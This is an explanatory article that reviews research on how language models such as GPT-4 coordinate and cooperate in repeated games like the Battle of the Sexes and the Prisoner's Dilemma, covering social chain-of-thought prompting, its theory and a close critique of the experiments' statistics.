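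The proof relies on every player choosing its move deterministically, so each next move is certain even if the other players don't know it yet. A player whose predictions become accurate must eventually put nearly all of the probability on the right move, so its guess is correct from then on. Once every player guesses correctly, each is playing a best response to what the others actually do, which is a Nash equilibrium. The argument fails if any player randomizes, as a language model may at a higher temperature, because even an accurate forecaster will then often guess the wrong move.

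The assumption about learning is the demanding one. Kang derives it from the "grain of truth" condition, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced in 1993. Under this condition, no player may start out by assigning zero probability to something that can actually happen. The two players who expect each other to repeat their last move violate it, because each has ruled out the switching that its partner does. The two mirror-image copies must also violate it, because they would eventually match if they satisfied it, and they never do.

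In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the stage game, so under Kang's conditions players who follow SCoT end up defecting. In the Battle of the Sexes, they end up matching in every round. They may settle on Football, settle on Ballet or take turns, because both ways of matching are equilibria of the stage game. Turn-taking is thus compatible with one-step prediction, but the theorem does not show that it is more likely than the alternatives. The theorem also sets no limit on how long the players take to reach these outcomes, so it does not guarantee them within a ten-round game.

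### Predicting a whole strategy

In the method Kang calls posterior-sampling best response (PS-BR), the model identifies its partner's whole strategy. A posterior is a set of probabilities that a player has updated based on what it has seen. At each point in the game, the player draws one complete strategy for its partner from its posterior, then follows the plan for the rest of the game that does best against that strategy.

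A strategy in this sense is a rule that gives a move for every possible history, such as "cooperate until the other player defects, then always defect." A player that forecasts its partner's strategy can therefore work out how its own move would change the partner's later moves, which it can't do from a forecast of a single move. The player also adds up payoffs over all future rounds, giving each round a fraction λ, the discount factor, of the previous round's weight. The discount factor has the same effect as the continuation probability p.

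In a game with p = 0.75, a player might believe there is a 60% chance that its partner retaliates permanently and a 40% chance that its partner always defects. Under SCoT, the player predicts that the partner will cooperate and responds by defecting. Under PS-BR, the player samples one of the two types from its beliefs, so it has a 60% chance of drawing the retaliator and cooperating, and a 40% chance of drawing the defector and defecting. The partner's first move then reveals its actual type. If the player has cooperated with a retaliator, both can keep cooperating until the game ends.

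Drawing strategies at random lowers a player's expected payoff in this example, where a player who weighed both possibilities would have cooperated for certain. Kang chose random draws because language models' decisions resemble draws from their beliefs more than exact maximization. With payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss from sampling is at most the probability that two independent draws would give different strategies, which is 48% before the first round of the example and zero after it.

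Ordinary play never resolves some doubts about a partner. A partner who has cooperated in every round may be a retaliator, who would respond to one defection by defecting forever, or an unconditional cooperator. The two behave identically until someone defects, but the best response to a retaliator is to cooperate and the best response to an unconditional cooperator is to defect. Suppose a player assigns a 10% probability to the unconditional cooperator, and in each round samples one of the two types from this belief and plays the best response to it. The player then has a 65% chance of defecting at least once in ten rounds, which would permanently end cooperation with a retaliator.

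Kang proves that players who use PS-BR eventually behave almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium of the remaining repeated game. The result requires each player to consider a finite list of strategies that includes its partner's real one. The evidence must also eventually rule out every strategy on the list that would call for a different response, and the players must follow the plans they select. Kang also restricts the theory to games in which at least one player could commit openly to an action and still earn at least its security level. This condition is another form of Littman and Stone's Bully calculation. The Battle of the Sexes and the Prisoner's Dilemma meet it, but rock-paper-scissors does not, because any move a player announces will lose.

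For the Prisoner's Dilemma, this is an advance on one-step prediction, since sustained cooperation can be an equilibrium of the repeated game. Constant defection can also be an equilibrium, so players who start out expecting each other to defect may do so from the first round, find their expectations confirmed and never cooperate. In later simulations with a small open model, Kang told the players which cooperative pattern to expect, and only those using PS-BR could reliably keep to it.

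### Focal points

Better prediction does not settle which of several equilibria the players should choose. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested that people often solve this problem with focal points, options that stand out for reasons other than their payoffs. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who each pick a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if they pick the same one. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs win. Yet people often converge on numbers such as 1, 50 or 100, although a match on any number wins the same prize.

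Aharon and colleagues express this with a salience function S, which assigns each equilibrium e a score for how much it stands out. The focal equilibrium is the one with the highest score:

e* ∈ arg max_e S(e).

This helps only if the players agree on which option scores highest and break ties the same way. A focal point then gives them something the mirror-image copies lacked, a reason for both to choose Football or both to choose Ballet. "Choose whatever the rules mention first" works if both players see the rules in the same order, but "Choose your favourite" doesn't, because their favourites differ.

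In a repeated game, the players' own history can break the symmetry between them. Once they match for the first time, one has won 10 points and the other 7. Both can then apply the rule "whoever got less last time gets their favourite next", which leads them to choose the same option and take turns. But "keep doing what worked" is just as easy to apply, and if each player follows a different rule, they mismatch in the next round. A player predicting its partner's next move is therefore guessing which of the two rules its partner finds more natural.

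Language models, like people, tend to converge on answers that stand out, but the answers that stand out to them are not always the same. Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models a set of questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Depending on the version, participants simply picked an answer, guessed what someone else would pick, or tried to coordinate. In the picking version, the models agreed with each other more than people did. Their advantage narrowed in the guessing and coordination versions, where people in Nottingham clearly did better than the models. The models relied more than people on cues such as the order or structure of the options, and did poorly when the obvious answer depended on local culture.

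Aharon and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of two open models from low to high and found that coordination did not clearly improve and sometimes declined. The larger model often wrote an increasingly elaborate rationale and then made an arbitrary choice, such as the first option in a list that the experimenters had shuffled. Telling the models to choose the option most salient to humans had little effect, but telling them to choose the one most culturally relevant to humans raised their coordination to human levels or above.

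These were games of pure coordination, in which the players didn't care which answer they agreed on. Aharon and colleagues also used a game with conflicting interests, in which two players on a board each decide who should get each of several disks. If they agree, the chosen player receives the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Every allocation both players agree on is an equilibrium, so five disks give 32 equilibria. When Aharon and colleagues paired the larger open model with recorded human choices, it performed about as well as a simple strategy that gives each disk to the nearer player. Distance is a convenient focal point because both players can see it and it favours each of them some of the time, but a single round of the Battle of the Sexes has no such cue.

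## The original experiments between models

Akata and colleagues arrived at SCoT after running a broad tournament to find the kinds of games that language models play badly. The published version covers five models: GPT-4, text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002 from OpenAI, Claude 2 from Anthropic, and Llama 2 70B from Meta. The results describe the models of 2023 and may not hold for current ones.

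The models played each other and themselves in games from six families. Each game lasted ten rounds, and each model took both player positions, at a temperature of zero. Akata and colleagues scored each player by dividing its points by the most it could have earned if both players had played to maximize its points.

| Family | What characterizes it | GPT-4 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win–win | One outcome is best for both players | 0.992 | 0.988 |
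| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each gains by defecting, and both lose by it | 0.871 | 0.841 |
| Unfair | One player can always win by playing properly | 0.836 | 0.833 |
| Cyclic | No pair of choices is stable | 0.806 | 0.793 |
| Biased | Both want to match but prefer different matches | 0.798 | 0.794 |
| Second-best | Both do better by settling for their second-best outcome | 0.763 | 0.735 |

The Battle of the Sexes belongs to the biased family. From the gap between 0.871 and 0.798, Akata and colleagues concluded that the models do well when self-interest is rewarded and badly when they have to coordinate. The gap justifies a closer look, but it doesn't measure how badly the models coordinate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, a player can get the maximum of 10 points a round only by defecting against a cooperator. Two players who always cooperate each score 0.8, so a player who scores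 higher has exploited the other. In the Battle of the Sexes, perfect turn-taking scores 0.85. GPT-4 also did worse in the second-best family than in the biased one.

The article gives a total of 1,224 games, which seems too low for five models. Five models have 25 ordered pairings, which would make 3,400 games across the 136 payoff matrices. The published total equals 136 matrices times the nine ordered pairings of three models, and the 2023 preprint, which tested only three models, gives the same total. The team probably didn't update the number when it added Claude 2 and Llama 2.

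### GPT-4 sticks to its favourite

The team then examined the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes more closely, adding partners that follow simple scripts. In the Battle of the Sexes, one partner always chooses Football, one always chooses Ballet, and one alternates.

As Player 1, GPT-4 chose Football in all ten rounds against the alternating partner. It therefore earned only 50 of the possible 85 points.

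GPT-4 was more rigid with some partners than with others. When it was Player 1 and its partner always chose Ballet, it chose Football in four rounds and Ballet in six, earning 42 points. When it was Player 2 and its partner always chose Football, it chose Ballet in every round, and both players scored zero. Akata and colleagues write that GPT-4 plays well against partners who choose only one option, and give the partner that always chooses Football as an example. That example holds only when GPT-4 is Player 1, the player who earns more when both choose Football.

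The result against the alternating partner held across different wordings of the prompt. GPT-4 matched its partner half the time in all nine combinations of three pairs of letters for the options and three units for the payoffs (points, dollars or coins). It also didn't start alternating when the researchers shuffled the order of the options, or when they presented the game as a cooking competition or a collaborative project.

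In the most informative check, Akata and colleagues gradually shifted the payoffs from favouring one option to favouring the other, and GPT-4 switched from always choosing the first to always choosing the second. It was therefore responding to the payoffs and not just favouring a particular letter used as a label. But it did not take turns at any stage of the shift.

The base prompt sets no goal, so GPT-4 might simply have named the option it would like, and these checks don't rule that out. The team added explicit goals to the prompt in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the article doesn't list this among the checks for the Battle of the Sexes.

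### It could predict the pattern

GPT-4 failed to alternate even though it could predict the alternating partner's moves. Akata and colleagues tested its predictions in two set-ups. When GPT-4 was a player in the game, it predicted the partner's next move correctly from round 5 onwards. In the other set-up, GPT-4 was an outside observer. The prompt presented the history of its own game against the alternating partner as a game between two other players and asked what one of them would do next. GPT-4 then predicted correctly from round 3.

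The difference between rounds 3 and 5 is hard to interpret. Akata and colleagues compare it to a finding that some autistic children handle a situation better when it is presented in non-social terms. The comparison is loose because both of GPT-4's tasks were about people playing a game. The difference is also only two rounds and might not replicate.

### What changed with SCoT

SCoT put the missing step into the procedure. In Player 1's seat, GPT-4 now matched the alternating partner in 80% of rounds instead of 50%, and it chose Football 70% of the time instead of always. These two percentages reveal more than they seem to. The partner chose each option five times, so GPT-4 can have matched eight times and chosen Football seven times only if it matched in all five Football rounds and three of the five Ballet rounds. The article says that GPT-4 started alternating from round 5, which places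 the two misses in rounds 2 and 4. The game must have gone like this, with F for Football and B for Ballet:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | F | B | F | B | F | B | F | B | F | B |
| GPT-4, base prompt | F | F | F | F | F | F | F | F | F | F |
| GPT-4, SCoT | F | F | F | F | F | B | F | B | F | B |

The preprint dates the alternation to round 6, when GPT-4 first chose Ballet. This is consistent with the alternating stretch starting in round 5.

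GPT-4's score rose from 50 to 71 points and its partner's from 35 to 65, exactly as expected if GPT-4 chose its favourite until its forecasts became reliable and then followed them. When playing, it predicted correctly from round 5, so round 6 was the first in which following a correct forecast meant choosing Ballet. Had it forecast as well as it did when observing, it would have switched in round 4 and earned 78. GPT-4 therefore no longer failed to act on its forecasts, and the remaining shortfall from 85 was due to slow forecasting.

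Akata and colleagues discuss that game in the text of their article. They also published heat maps, which are grids with a row for each Player 1, a column for each Player 2 and a percentage in each cell. One grid gives the share of rounds in which the players matched, and another gives the share in which Player 1 chose Football. Together they show how GPT-4 did against each scripted partner, both as Player 1 and as Player 2.

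| Partner's script | GPT-4's seat | Matches, base | Matches, SCoT | GPT-4's points, base | GPT-4's points, SCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates | Player 1 | 50% | 80% | 50 | 71 |
| Alternates | Player 2 | 50% | 30% | 50 | 21 to 30 |
| Always its own favourite | Player 1 | 60% | 90% | 42 | 63 |
| Always its own favourite | Player 2 | 0% | 100% | 0 | 70 |
| Always GPT-4's favourite | Player 1 | 100% | 100% | 100 | 100 |
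| Always GPT-4's favourite | Player 2 | 100% | 90% | 100 | 90 |

(The points are worked out from the percentages. The base score of 50 as Player 2 assumes that GPT-4 chose Ballet throughout, as it did against the other scripts from that seat.)

#### Turn-taking in one seat only

With the seats swapped, SCoT made GPT-4 worse at matching the alternating partner. It matched in three rounds out of ten, whereas always choosing the same option would have matched in five. Across both seats, GPT-4 averaged at most 50.5 points with SCoT and 50 without it. This is a serious qualification because the alternating partner motivated the technique, but the article's main text doesn't mention it.

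The first move may partly explain this. As Player 2 under SCoT, GPT-4 opened with Football, while the alternating partner opened with Ballet, the option that favoured GPT-4. If GPT-4 then copied its partner's last move until round 7 and followed the alternating pattern after that, it would have matched three times. This is a guess, because the heat maps don't record Player 2's individual moves and other sequences would give the same total.

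#### Giving way

SCoT had a more consistent effect against partners that always chose their own preferred option. GPT-4 began choosing the partner's option almost immediately as Player 1 and in the first round as Player 2. In both roles it scored more than it had without SCoT, but less than its partner. Its score as Player 2 rose from 0 points to 70, the largest gain in the experiment.

The results with the other language models were similar. As Player 2, Claude 2 and text-davinci-003 often kept choosing their preferred option. With SCoT, GPT-4's match rate rose from 50% to 80% with Claude 2 and from 40% to 80% with text-davinci-003. Across the eight partners other than SCoT itself, the average match rate rose from 70% to 90% when GPT-4 was Player 1, and from about 38% to 89% when it was Player 2. In both roles, nearly all of the improvement came from GPT-4 choosing its less preferred option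 more often.

#### Two SCoT players

When both players were copies of GPT-4 using SCoT, they chose Football together in all ten rounds. Player 1 earned 100 points and Player 2 earned 70. Taking turns would have produced the same total but split it evenly.

Something must have broken the symmetry between the two copies, most likely in the first round. Under the base prompt, each copy of GPT-4 opened with its own favourite. Under SCoT, GPT-4 opened with Football as both players. That is a sensible choice for Player 2 if it expects Player 1 to pick its own favourite. But if Player 1 had expected the same of Player 2, it would have opened with Ballet. The payoffs alone can't explain this difference between the players, but the order of the options might, because both players see Football first. Once they had matched on Football, each had good reason to expect the other to repeat it.

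Llama 2 chose Football in every round, as either player and whatever its partner did, and so did text-davinci-002. Two copies of Llama 2 therefore also matched 100% of the time on Player 1's favourite, without adapting. A perfect score in self-play can't distinguish a pair that forecasts well from a pair that always picks the same option. SCoT differs from Llama 2 in how it played against the partners that preferred Ballet. Akata and colleagues shuffled the order of the options as a check on the base prompt, but they don't report doing so for two SCoT players. Showing the two players the options in different orders would test whether the forecasts or the order had led them to match.

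#### Who benefits from using it

The heat maps also show what happens when only one of two GPT-4 players uses SCoT. In each cell below, the first number is Player 1's points and the second is Player 2's.

| | Player 2: base prompt | Player 2: SCoT |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: base prompt** | 42, 60 | 100, 70 |
| **Player 1: SCoT** | 63, 90 | 100, 70 |

(The numbers in the left-hand column assume that Player 2 always chose Ballet. The match rates in those games are identical to the ones against the partner that really did.)

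Each player gains from switching to SCoT when the other uses the base prompt. But if Player 1 already uses SCoT, Player 2 scores higher without it, with 90 points instead of 70. The choice of prompt thus becomes a mixed-motive game in which someone has to be flexible and each player would prefer it to be the other. An operator who cares only about its own agent might reasonably decline to use SCoT if it expected everyone else to use it. These are four individual games, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the pattern is what we would expect from the theory of followers and bullies.

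### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Akata and colleagues did not include SCoT in the heat maps for the Prisoner's Dilemma. All of the evidence for the technique between models therefore comes from the Battle of the Sexes, and they did not test its effect on cooperation until their experiment with people. Their results for the base prompt are still useful because they show how the models play without SCoT.

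One scripted partner in this game always cooperates, one always defects, and one defects in the first round and cooperates in the other nine. The third tests whether a model can forgive. GPT-4 cooperated with it in the first round, earned nothing, and then defected in the remaining nine, although its partner cooperated in all of them. GPT-4 earned 90 points and its partner 10. If GPT-4 had cooperated in every round, it would have earned 72 and its partner 82.

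Akata and colleagues call GPT-4 "particularly unforgiving and selfish". "Unforgiving" fits this game, where GPT-4 behaved like a player that cooperates until its partner defects, but "selfish" doesn't fit the rest of its behavior very well. GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds with the partner that always cooperated, and earned 80 points when it could have taken 100. It also cooperated in every round with a copy of itself, including round ten, when its partner could no longer retaliate.

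GPT-4's games against Claude 2 don't quite fit that description either. As Player 1, GPT-4 cooperated in three rounds and scored 43 points, which is possible only if Claude 2 cooperated in one of those rounds and defected in the other two. GPT-4 must therefore have cooperated again after Claude 2 defected against it, which a player that never forgives would not do. As Player 2, GPT-4 cooperated in three rounds in which Claude 2 defected. The article's statement that GPT-4 permanently switches to defection after a single bad experience is therefore a little too strong.

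The article also says that GPT-4 generally played better than all the other agents, which must refer to the other agents taken as a group. Averaged over all eight partners, GPT-4 scored about 73 points as Player 1, while Claude 2, which defected in 80% or 90% of rounds, scored about 79, and the script that always defects scored 80. Defecting earned high scores because several of the partners were easy to exploit. Llama 2 and text-davinci-002, for example, never defected against anyone.

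#### What made GPT-4 forgive

The team varied the prompt in this game too, changing the labels, the units and the order of the options, using cover stories, describing the payoffs in words, lengthening the game and telling GPT-4 what its goal was. Joint cooperation with the partner that defects once stayed at or below 10% in every combination of labels and units except two, both of which used coins. Akata and colleagues conclude that the wording was not responsible for GPT-4's unforgiving play. That is broadly right, but the exceptions with coins are odd and suggest that this behavior wasn't completely stable.

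They then told GPT-4 in advance that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds and earned 95 points, the maximum possible against this partner. Of the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments between models, this one comes closest to testing SCoT, because it gives GPT-4 an accurate forecast for the whole game. The forecast did not produce cooperation, even in round one, where GPT-4 had cooperated without it.

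Mentioning in the prompt that the other player sometimes makes mistakes had the opposite effect, and GPT-4 went back to cooperating with the partner that had defected once. According to the preprint, this happened in round 3. If GPT-4 cooperated from then until the end, both players finished with 74 points, which is 16 fewer for GPT-4 and 64 more for its partner than if GPT-4 had not forgiven the defection. Text-davinci-003, an older model, retaliated once and then forgave the same partner without being told about mistakes.

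The note about mistakes and the description of the partner's plans both concern the other player, but they moved GPT-4 in opposite directions. GPT-4 learned from the description that it could defect without being punished. The note gave it a charitable way to read a past move, though GPT-4 may also have taken the note as a hint that the experimenters wanted it to be forgiving. In either case, a single sentence that did not ask for a prediction could shift GPT-4 towards cooperation.

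Akata and colleagues mention further tests in which GPT-4 did not change its play in the last round or when they varied the probability of another round. People usually cooperate more when the game is likely to go on. They suggest that GPT-4 lacks backward induction and long-term planning, and focuses on the immediate context because its developers trained it to predict the next token. The results fit a lack of backward induction and planning, but the explanation from training is speculative. A player that cared only about the current round would also have defected against a steady cooperator, which GPT-4 did not do.

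### Single games and a missing control

Each cell of the heat maps appears to come from one ten-round game. Every percentage is a multiple of ten, and the scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma are totals that a single game can produce. If so, the rise from 50% to 80% against the alternating partner and the rise from 60% to 90% against the partner that always chose Ballet each amount to a difference of three rounds in one game.

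One game would be enough if GPT-4 always gave the same answer to the same prompt, which a temperature of zero is meant to achieve. The heat maps allow a check of this. The script that always chooses Football, Llama 2, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 all chose Football in every round against GPT-4 as Player 2. GPT-4 received the same moves from all four, so the games should have been identical. Under the base prompt, GPT-4 matched the first two partners in no rounds, text-davinci-002 in one and text-davinci-003 in six. Either GPT-4 sometimes answered identical prompts differently, or the prompts differed in some way that the article doesn't describe. Chance or an unknown detail therefore changed the match rate by 60 percentage points, twice the headline effect of SCoT.

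Some of the results are less doubtful than others. GPT-4's base result against the alternating partner is solid, because it was 50% in both seats and in all nine combinations of labels and units. The SCoT result it is compared with rests on two games, one at 80% and the other at 30%. The tendency to give way is better supported. Under SCoT, GPT-4 matched all four of the partners that always chose Football, and did so in every round. Across eight partners and two seats, SCoT raised the match rate in 11 of 16 comparisons, left it at 100% in three and lowered it in two. The comparisons are not independent, because several of the partners played identically, but luck is unlikely to explain all of them.

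Akata and colleagues report no statistical test of SCoT's effect in these games. They do test whether GPT-4 outscored the other agents, but their test for the Prisoner's Dilemma has about 153 degrees of freedom, more than the data seem to allow. Degrees of freedom can't exceed the number of observations, and the heat map's 64 cells give only 128 observations if each cell is one game with two scores. The analysis probably counted each round separately. Rounds of the same game are closely related, since a model that has defected once tends to go on defecting, so treating them as independent makes a difference look more certain than it is.

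The team saw GPT-4 fail in a particular game, looked for a prompt that would fix the failure, and reported the result from that same game. In the preprint they describe their analysis as exploratory and post hoc. This is a good way to discover a technique, but a technique chosen because it worked in one game will tend to look better there than elsewhere.

More runs would not show why SCoT helped, because the prompt adds an extra question and an intermediate answer as well as a reason to consider the partner. Akata and colleagues report no control condition with a non-social prompt of similar length, although they acknowledge that SCoT has much in common with ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning. They could have asked GPT-4 to work through the payoffs before it chose, or to think step by step. Either prompt might have led it to notice the alternation and respond to it, in which case the social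 content of SCoT would explain little of the improvement.

The timing of GPT-4's play gives some support to their interpretation. It began to follow the alternating partner when its forecasts became correct, as we would expect if the forecasts were guiding its moves. Two further conditions would have made the case much stronger. In one, GPT-4 would make the forecast, but the program would leave it out of the prompt for the move. If GPT-4 still improved, the forecast would not be the cause. In the other, the program would supply the partner's true next move, which would show how well GPT-4 can respond when the forecast is always right. This would be especially useful when GPT-4 was Player 2, where we can't tell whether it missed seven rounds because its forecasts were wrong or because it didn't act on correct forecasts.

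## Experiments with human partners

Akata and colleagues also tested SCoT with 195 people, each of whom played ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes and ten of the Prisoner's Dilemma against GPT-4. GPT-4 used the base prompt in both games with one group and SCoT in both games with the other.

The team recruited the participants through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers. Participants were 27 years old on average, spoke fluent English and had to answer every question in a comprehension test correctly before starting. They earned £3 plus a bonus of about a penny a point, up to £2. The team randomized each person's group and which game they played first. It excluded 21 people who failed to choose within 20 seconds in at least one round, apparently in addition to the 195.

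Participants read that they would face a different player in each game, who could be a person or an artificial agent. In fact, everyone played GPT-4 both times. Its prompt was reset for the second game, so it had no record of the first. After each game, participants guessed whether they had played a person or a machine, and the team told them the truth at the end.

### More matches, and perhaps more cooperation

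The article shows the groups' averages only in a bar graph and gives numbers only for the regression results. In the table, β is the estimated difference between the SCoT group and the base group. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data if the prompt has an effect divided by their probability if it has none, so values above 1 favour an effect. The last column illustrates each β by applying it to an example starting rate of 50%.

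| Outcome | β (95% interval) | Bayes factor | Approximate meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes: participant's score | 0.74 (0.32 to 1.15) | 80.6 | 7 more points over ten rounds |
| Battle of the Sexes: matching | 0.33 (0.15 to 0.51) | 13.4 | From 50% of rounds to 58% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: participant's score | 0.10 (−0.31 to 0.51) | 0.2 | 1 more point over ten rounds, or none |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: both cooperate | 0.24 (0.05 to 0.42) | 6.5 | From 50% of rounds to 56% |
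| Participant guesses "human" | 0.54 (misprinted) | 17.6 | From 50% of guesses to 63% |

These conversions depend on the units. The 0.74 is more likely to be in points per round than in standard deviations. Akata and colleagues describe their regression estimates as standardized, which would make it about three-quarters of a standard deviation, but with 195 people in two groups of similar size, the reported t of 3.49 corresponds to only half a standard deviation. For binary outcomes, β is most naturally a difference in log odds, so a β of 0.33 multiplies the odds of a match by 1.39.

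On this reading, the two results for the Battle of the Sexes are consistent. Eight more matches in every hundred rounds, each worth 7 or 10 points to the participant, add between 0.6 and 0.8 points a round. This modest gain amounts to slightly less than one extra match in a ten-round game, and about 7 pence in bonus. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had played against SCoT would have the higher score about 64% of the time, assuming scores roughly follow a bell curve. By comparison, SCoT had given GPT-4 three extra matches as Player 1 against the alternating script.

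The increase in matches could have come from more turn-taking or from GPT-4 giving way to people who insisted on their favourite, as it had with stubborn scripts. Participants' scores don't distinguish between these explanations, because an extra match raises them in either case. The main text also doesn't specify which position GPT-4 played, although SCoT had helped it follow the alternating script in only one of the two.

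In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a Bayes factor of 0.2 means that the observed scores are five times as probable if SCoT has no effect on them as if it has one. This is compatible with the rise in joint cooperation. Each player gains 3 points when both cooperate instead of both defecting, so six more such rounds in every hundred would add only 0.18 points a round. The interval for the score, from −0.31 to 0.51, is too wide to detect a change that small. If the extra cooperation came from participants who would otherwise have exploited a cooperative GPT-4, it would have lowered their scores from 10 points to 8 in each of those rounds.

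The evidence for the rise in cooperation is weaker than the evidence for the rise in matching. The cooperation result implies a standard error of about 0.094, and 1,950 independent rounds would give a standard error of at least about 0.09. The rounds were not independent, and the analysis seems to have made little allowance for this, so the interval should probably be wider. Its lower end is already close to zero. The same criticism applies to the matching result, but the participants' scores provide a separate check on it. The test of those scores appears to use one average per person, and its result is nearly as strong.

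### Whose behaviour changed

Akata and colleagues conclude that SCoT can increase GPT-4's "coordination and cooperation behaviour". However, joint cooperation depends on both players, so the rate could have risen because the human partners behaved differently. Predicting the other player's move does not by itself give a purely selfish player a reason to cooperate.

GPT-4 had not been very selfish toward the script that always cooperated, so correctly predicting that a person would cooperate may have encouraged it to cooperate too. Or participants may have mistaken the SCoT version for a person and treated it more kindly.

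Goodwill could also have carried over from one game to the other. The team reset GPT-4's prompt between games, but the participants remembered the first game. Someone who had just coordinated smoothly in the Battle of the Sexes might have started the Prisoner's Dilemma more trusting, even though they believed they had a new partner. Comparing the two groups only on the first game each person played would remove this effect but discard half the data.

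### Human or machine?

Participants were more likely to think GPT-4 was a person when it used SCoT. The reported 95% interval for this result, 0.05 to 0.42, must be wrong because it does not contain the estimate of 0.54. It is identical to the interval for joint cooperation, so someone probably copied it by mistake.

Recalculating the confidence interval from the published test statistic (z = 8.31) gives 0.41 to 0.67, which looks too narrow. The 195 participants made two guesses each, and a log-odds estimate from 390 guesses has a standard error of at least 0.20. The published figures imply 0.065, about what 3,900 guesses would give. The most likely explanation is that the analysis counted each guess ten times, once for every round of the game. Correcting for that widens the interval to roughly 0.14 to 0.94. The Bayes factor of 17.6 also suggests only moderately strong evidence, whereas a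 z of 8.31 would normally come with a Bayes factor in the millions. SCoT still appears to have made GPT-4 seem more human, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

In Helmholtz Munich's press release *AI Meets Game Theory*, Akata adds that participants "often couldn't tell they were playing with an AI". The experiment can't establish how well people tell humans from AI, because none of the opponents were human. A participant could have been right both times by always answering "machine", or wrong both times by always answering "human", without noticing anything about the play. To measure this ability, the team would have needed some participants to play each other.

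Participants also made their guesses after the games, so the guesses can't show what they believed while they were choosing. Believing that the partner was a person may have made people more accommodating, or the partner may have seemed human because the game had gone well. SCoT's extra model call may also have slowed GPT-4's replies, and participants could have mistaken the delay for a person thinking.

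### What the comparison isolates

Participants were randomly assigned to a version, which is good reason to think the prompt caused the difference in matching. The 21 exclusions complicate this slightly because people may have run out of time more often in one group than in the other. The experiment measures the effect of the whole SCoT procedure on how a person and GPT-4 play together.

In the experiment with people, the team used only SCoT because it had been the most reliable way to change GPT-4's behaviour in the earlier games. Like the games between models, the experiment had no control condition with a non-social prompt of similar length. It therefore shows that the benefit extends beyond scripted partners and other models to people, but not whether prediction produced the benefit.

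The SCoT study also lacks a comparison with pairs of people, so we can't tell whether SCoT brought GPT-4 close to human performance or only slightly improved a poor partner. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), a later study of the Prisoner's Dilemma, compares 126 people who played with a GPT-5.2 chatbot to 108 people from an earlier experiment who had played each other. Its games had no fixed end, unlike the ten-round games in the SCoT study.

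Every participant in the SCoT study played with GPT-4, which is now several generations old. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) applies SCoT to GPT-4.1, Gemini and DeepSeek, but its human participants played against computer algorithms, so it does not test how people interact with newer models that use SCoT.

These limits matter because Akata and colleagues suggest building a similar prompt into language models to improve their interactions with people, and Helmholtz Munich mentions supporting patients with chronic illness or anxiety. Both uses are very different from ten rounds of choosing between two options. Most importantly, a deployed assistant would often have to identify itself as a machine, and no one in this experiment knew for certain that they were playing one.

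### When people know it is a machine

People seem to play differently when they know their opponents are language models. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students at the University of Edinburgh play a guessing game. Each of three players chose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average won £3, with ties splitting the prize. If all players expect the others to reason this through, they choose zero, which is the Nash equilibrium. The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. Half of the students chose lower numbers against the models, by 18 points on average.

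The students who chose zero explained that they expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to be cooperative. ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 each chose 50, which matched neither expectation. Zero still won, because any number below 50 wins against two opponents who choose 50.

The order of the tasks may have affected the comparison, because the students always faced the models after playing six contests against other people and predicting those people's choices. They received no feedback during these tasks, but the practice and the predictions could have led them to reason further against the models. Barak and Costa-Gomes found that the shift came mainly from the roughly one in six students with high strategic ability, which could reflect either the task order or the change of opponent.

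If people expect a machine to cooperate, they may cooperate in return or take advantage of it. *Algorithm exploitation* (Deroy, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people trusted artificial partners to cooperate but cooperated less with them than with humans. *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern at Jaume I University in Spain, but only in repeated games. People cooperated less with an artificial agent than with a person when the Prisoner's Dilemma had a fixed number of rounds, but were equally likely to cooperate with either in a single round.

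The Spanish team also recorded what participants expected their partners to do, to separate distrust, where people defect because they expect defection, from exploitation, where they defect against someone they expect to cooperate. Participants exploited artificial agents more often than humans, even when the agent was acting for a human who would bear the loss. Better forecasts would not help a SCoT agent get such people to cooperate, since they would only lead it to defect in return.

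In the Battle of the Sexes, the same attitude could *increase* matching, because a person confident that the machine will give way can play Littman and Stone's Bully strategy, and a SCoT player yields to it. Disclosure might therefore leave the match rate unchanged or even raise it while making the payoffs less equal, so a future study should report both players' scores.

People's willingness to cooperate also depends on how the machine behaves. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), 60% to 80% of participants cooperated with a partner that offered to cooperate and kept its word, whether the partner was a person or an AI. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) gave language-model agents selfish, cooperative or fair personas in an experiment with 1,152 participants. Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation as people draw from each other,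 although they sometimes broke promises made before the game. This suggests a possible drawback of SCoT, which tends to make GPT-4 accommodating, because people may respond better to a partner that takes turns than to one that always yields.

An earlier version of that paper, *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (2024), calls people's lower cooperation with machines the "machine penalty" and describes hiding a machine's identity as an ethically questionable way to avoid it. Researchers can separate the effects of identity and behaviour by varying the label, as Bazazi et al. (2025) did with 402 participants in a Prisoner's Dilemma in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*. A similar test of SCoT would need four groups, so that each prompt could be tested both with an open "AI" label and with the original uncertainty about the partner's identity.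 If SCoT raised matching equally in both conditions, its benefit would not depend on participants mistaking the agent for a person.

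## Later tests in two-player games

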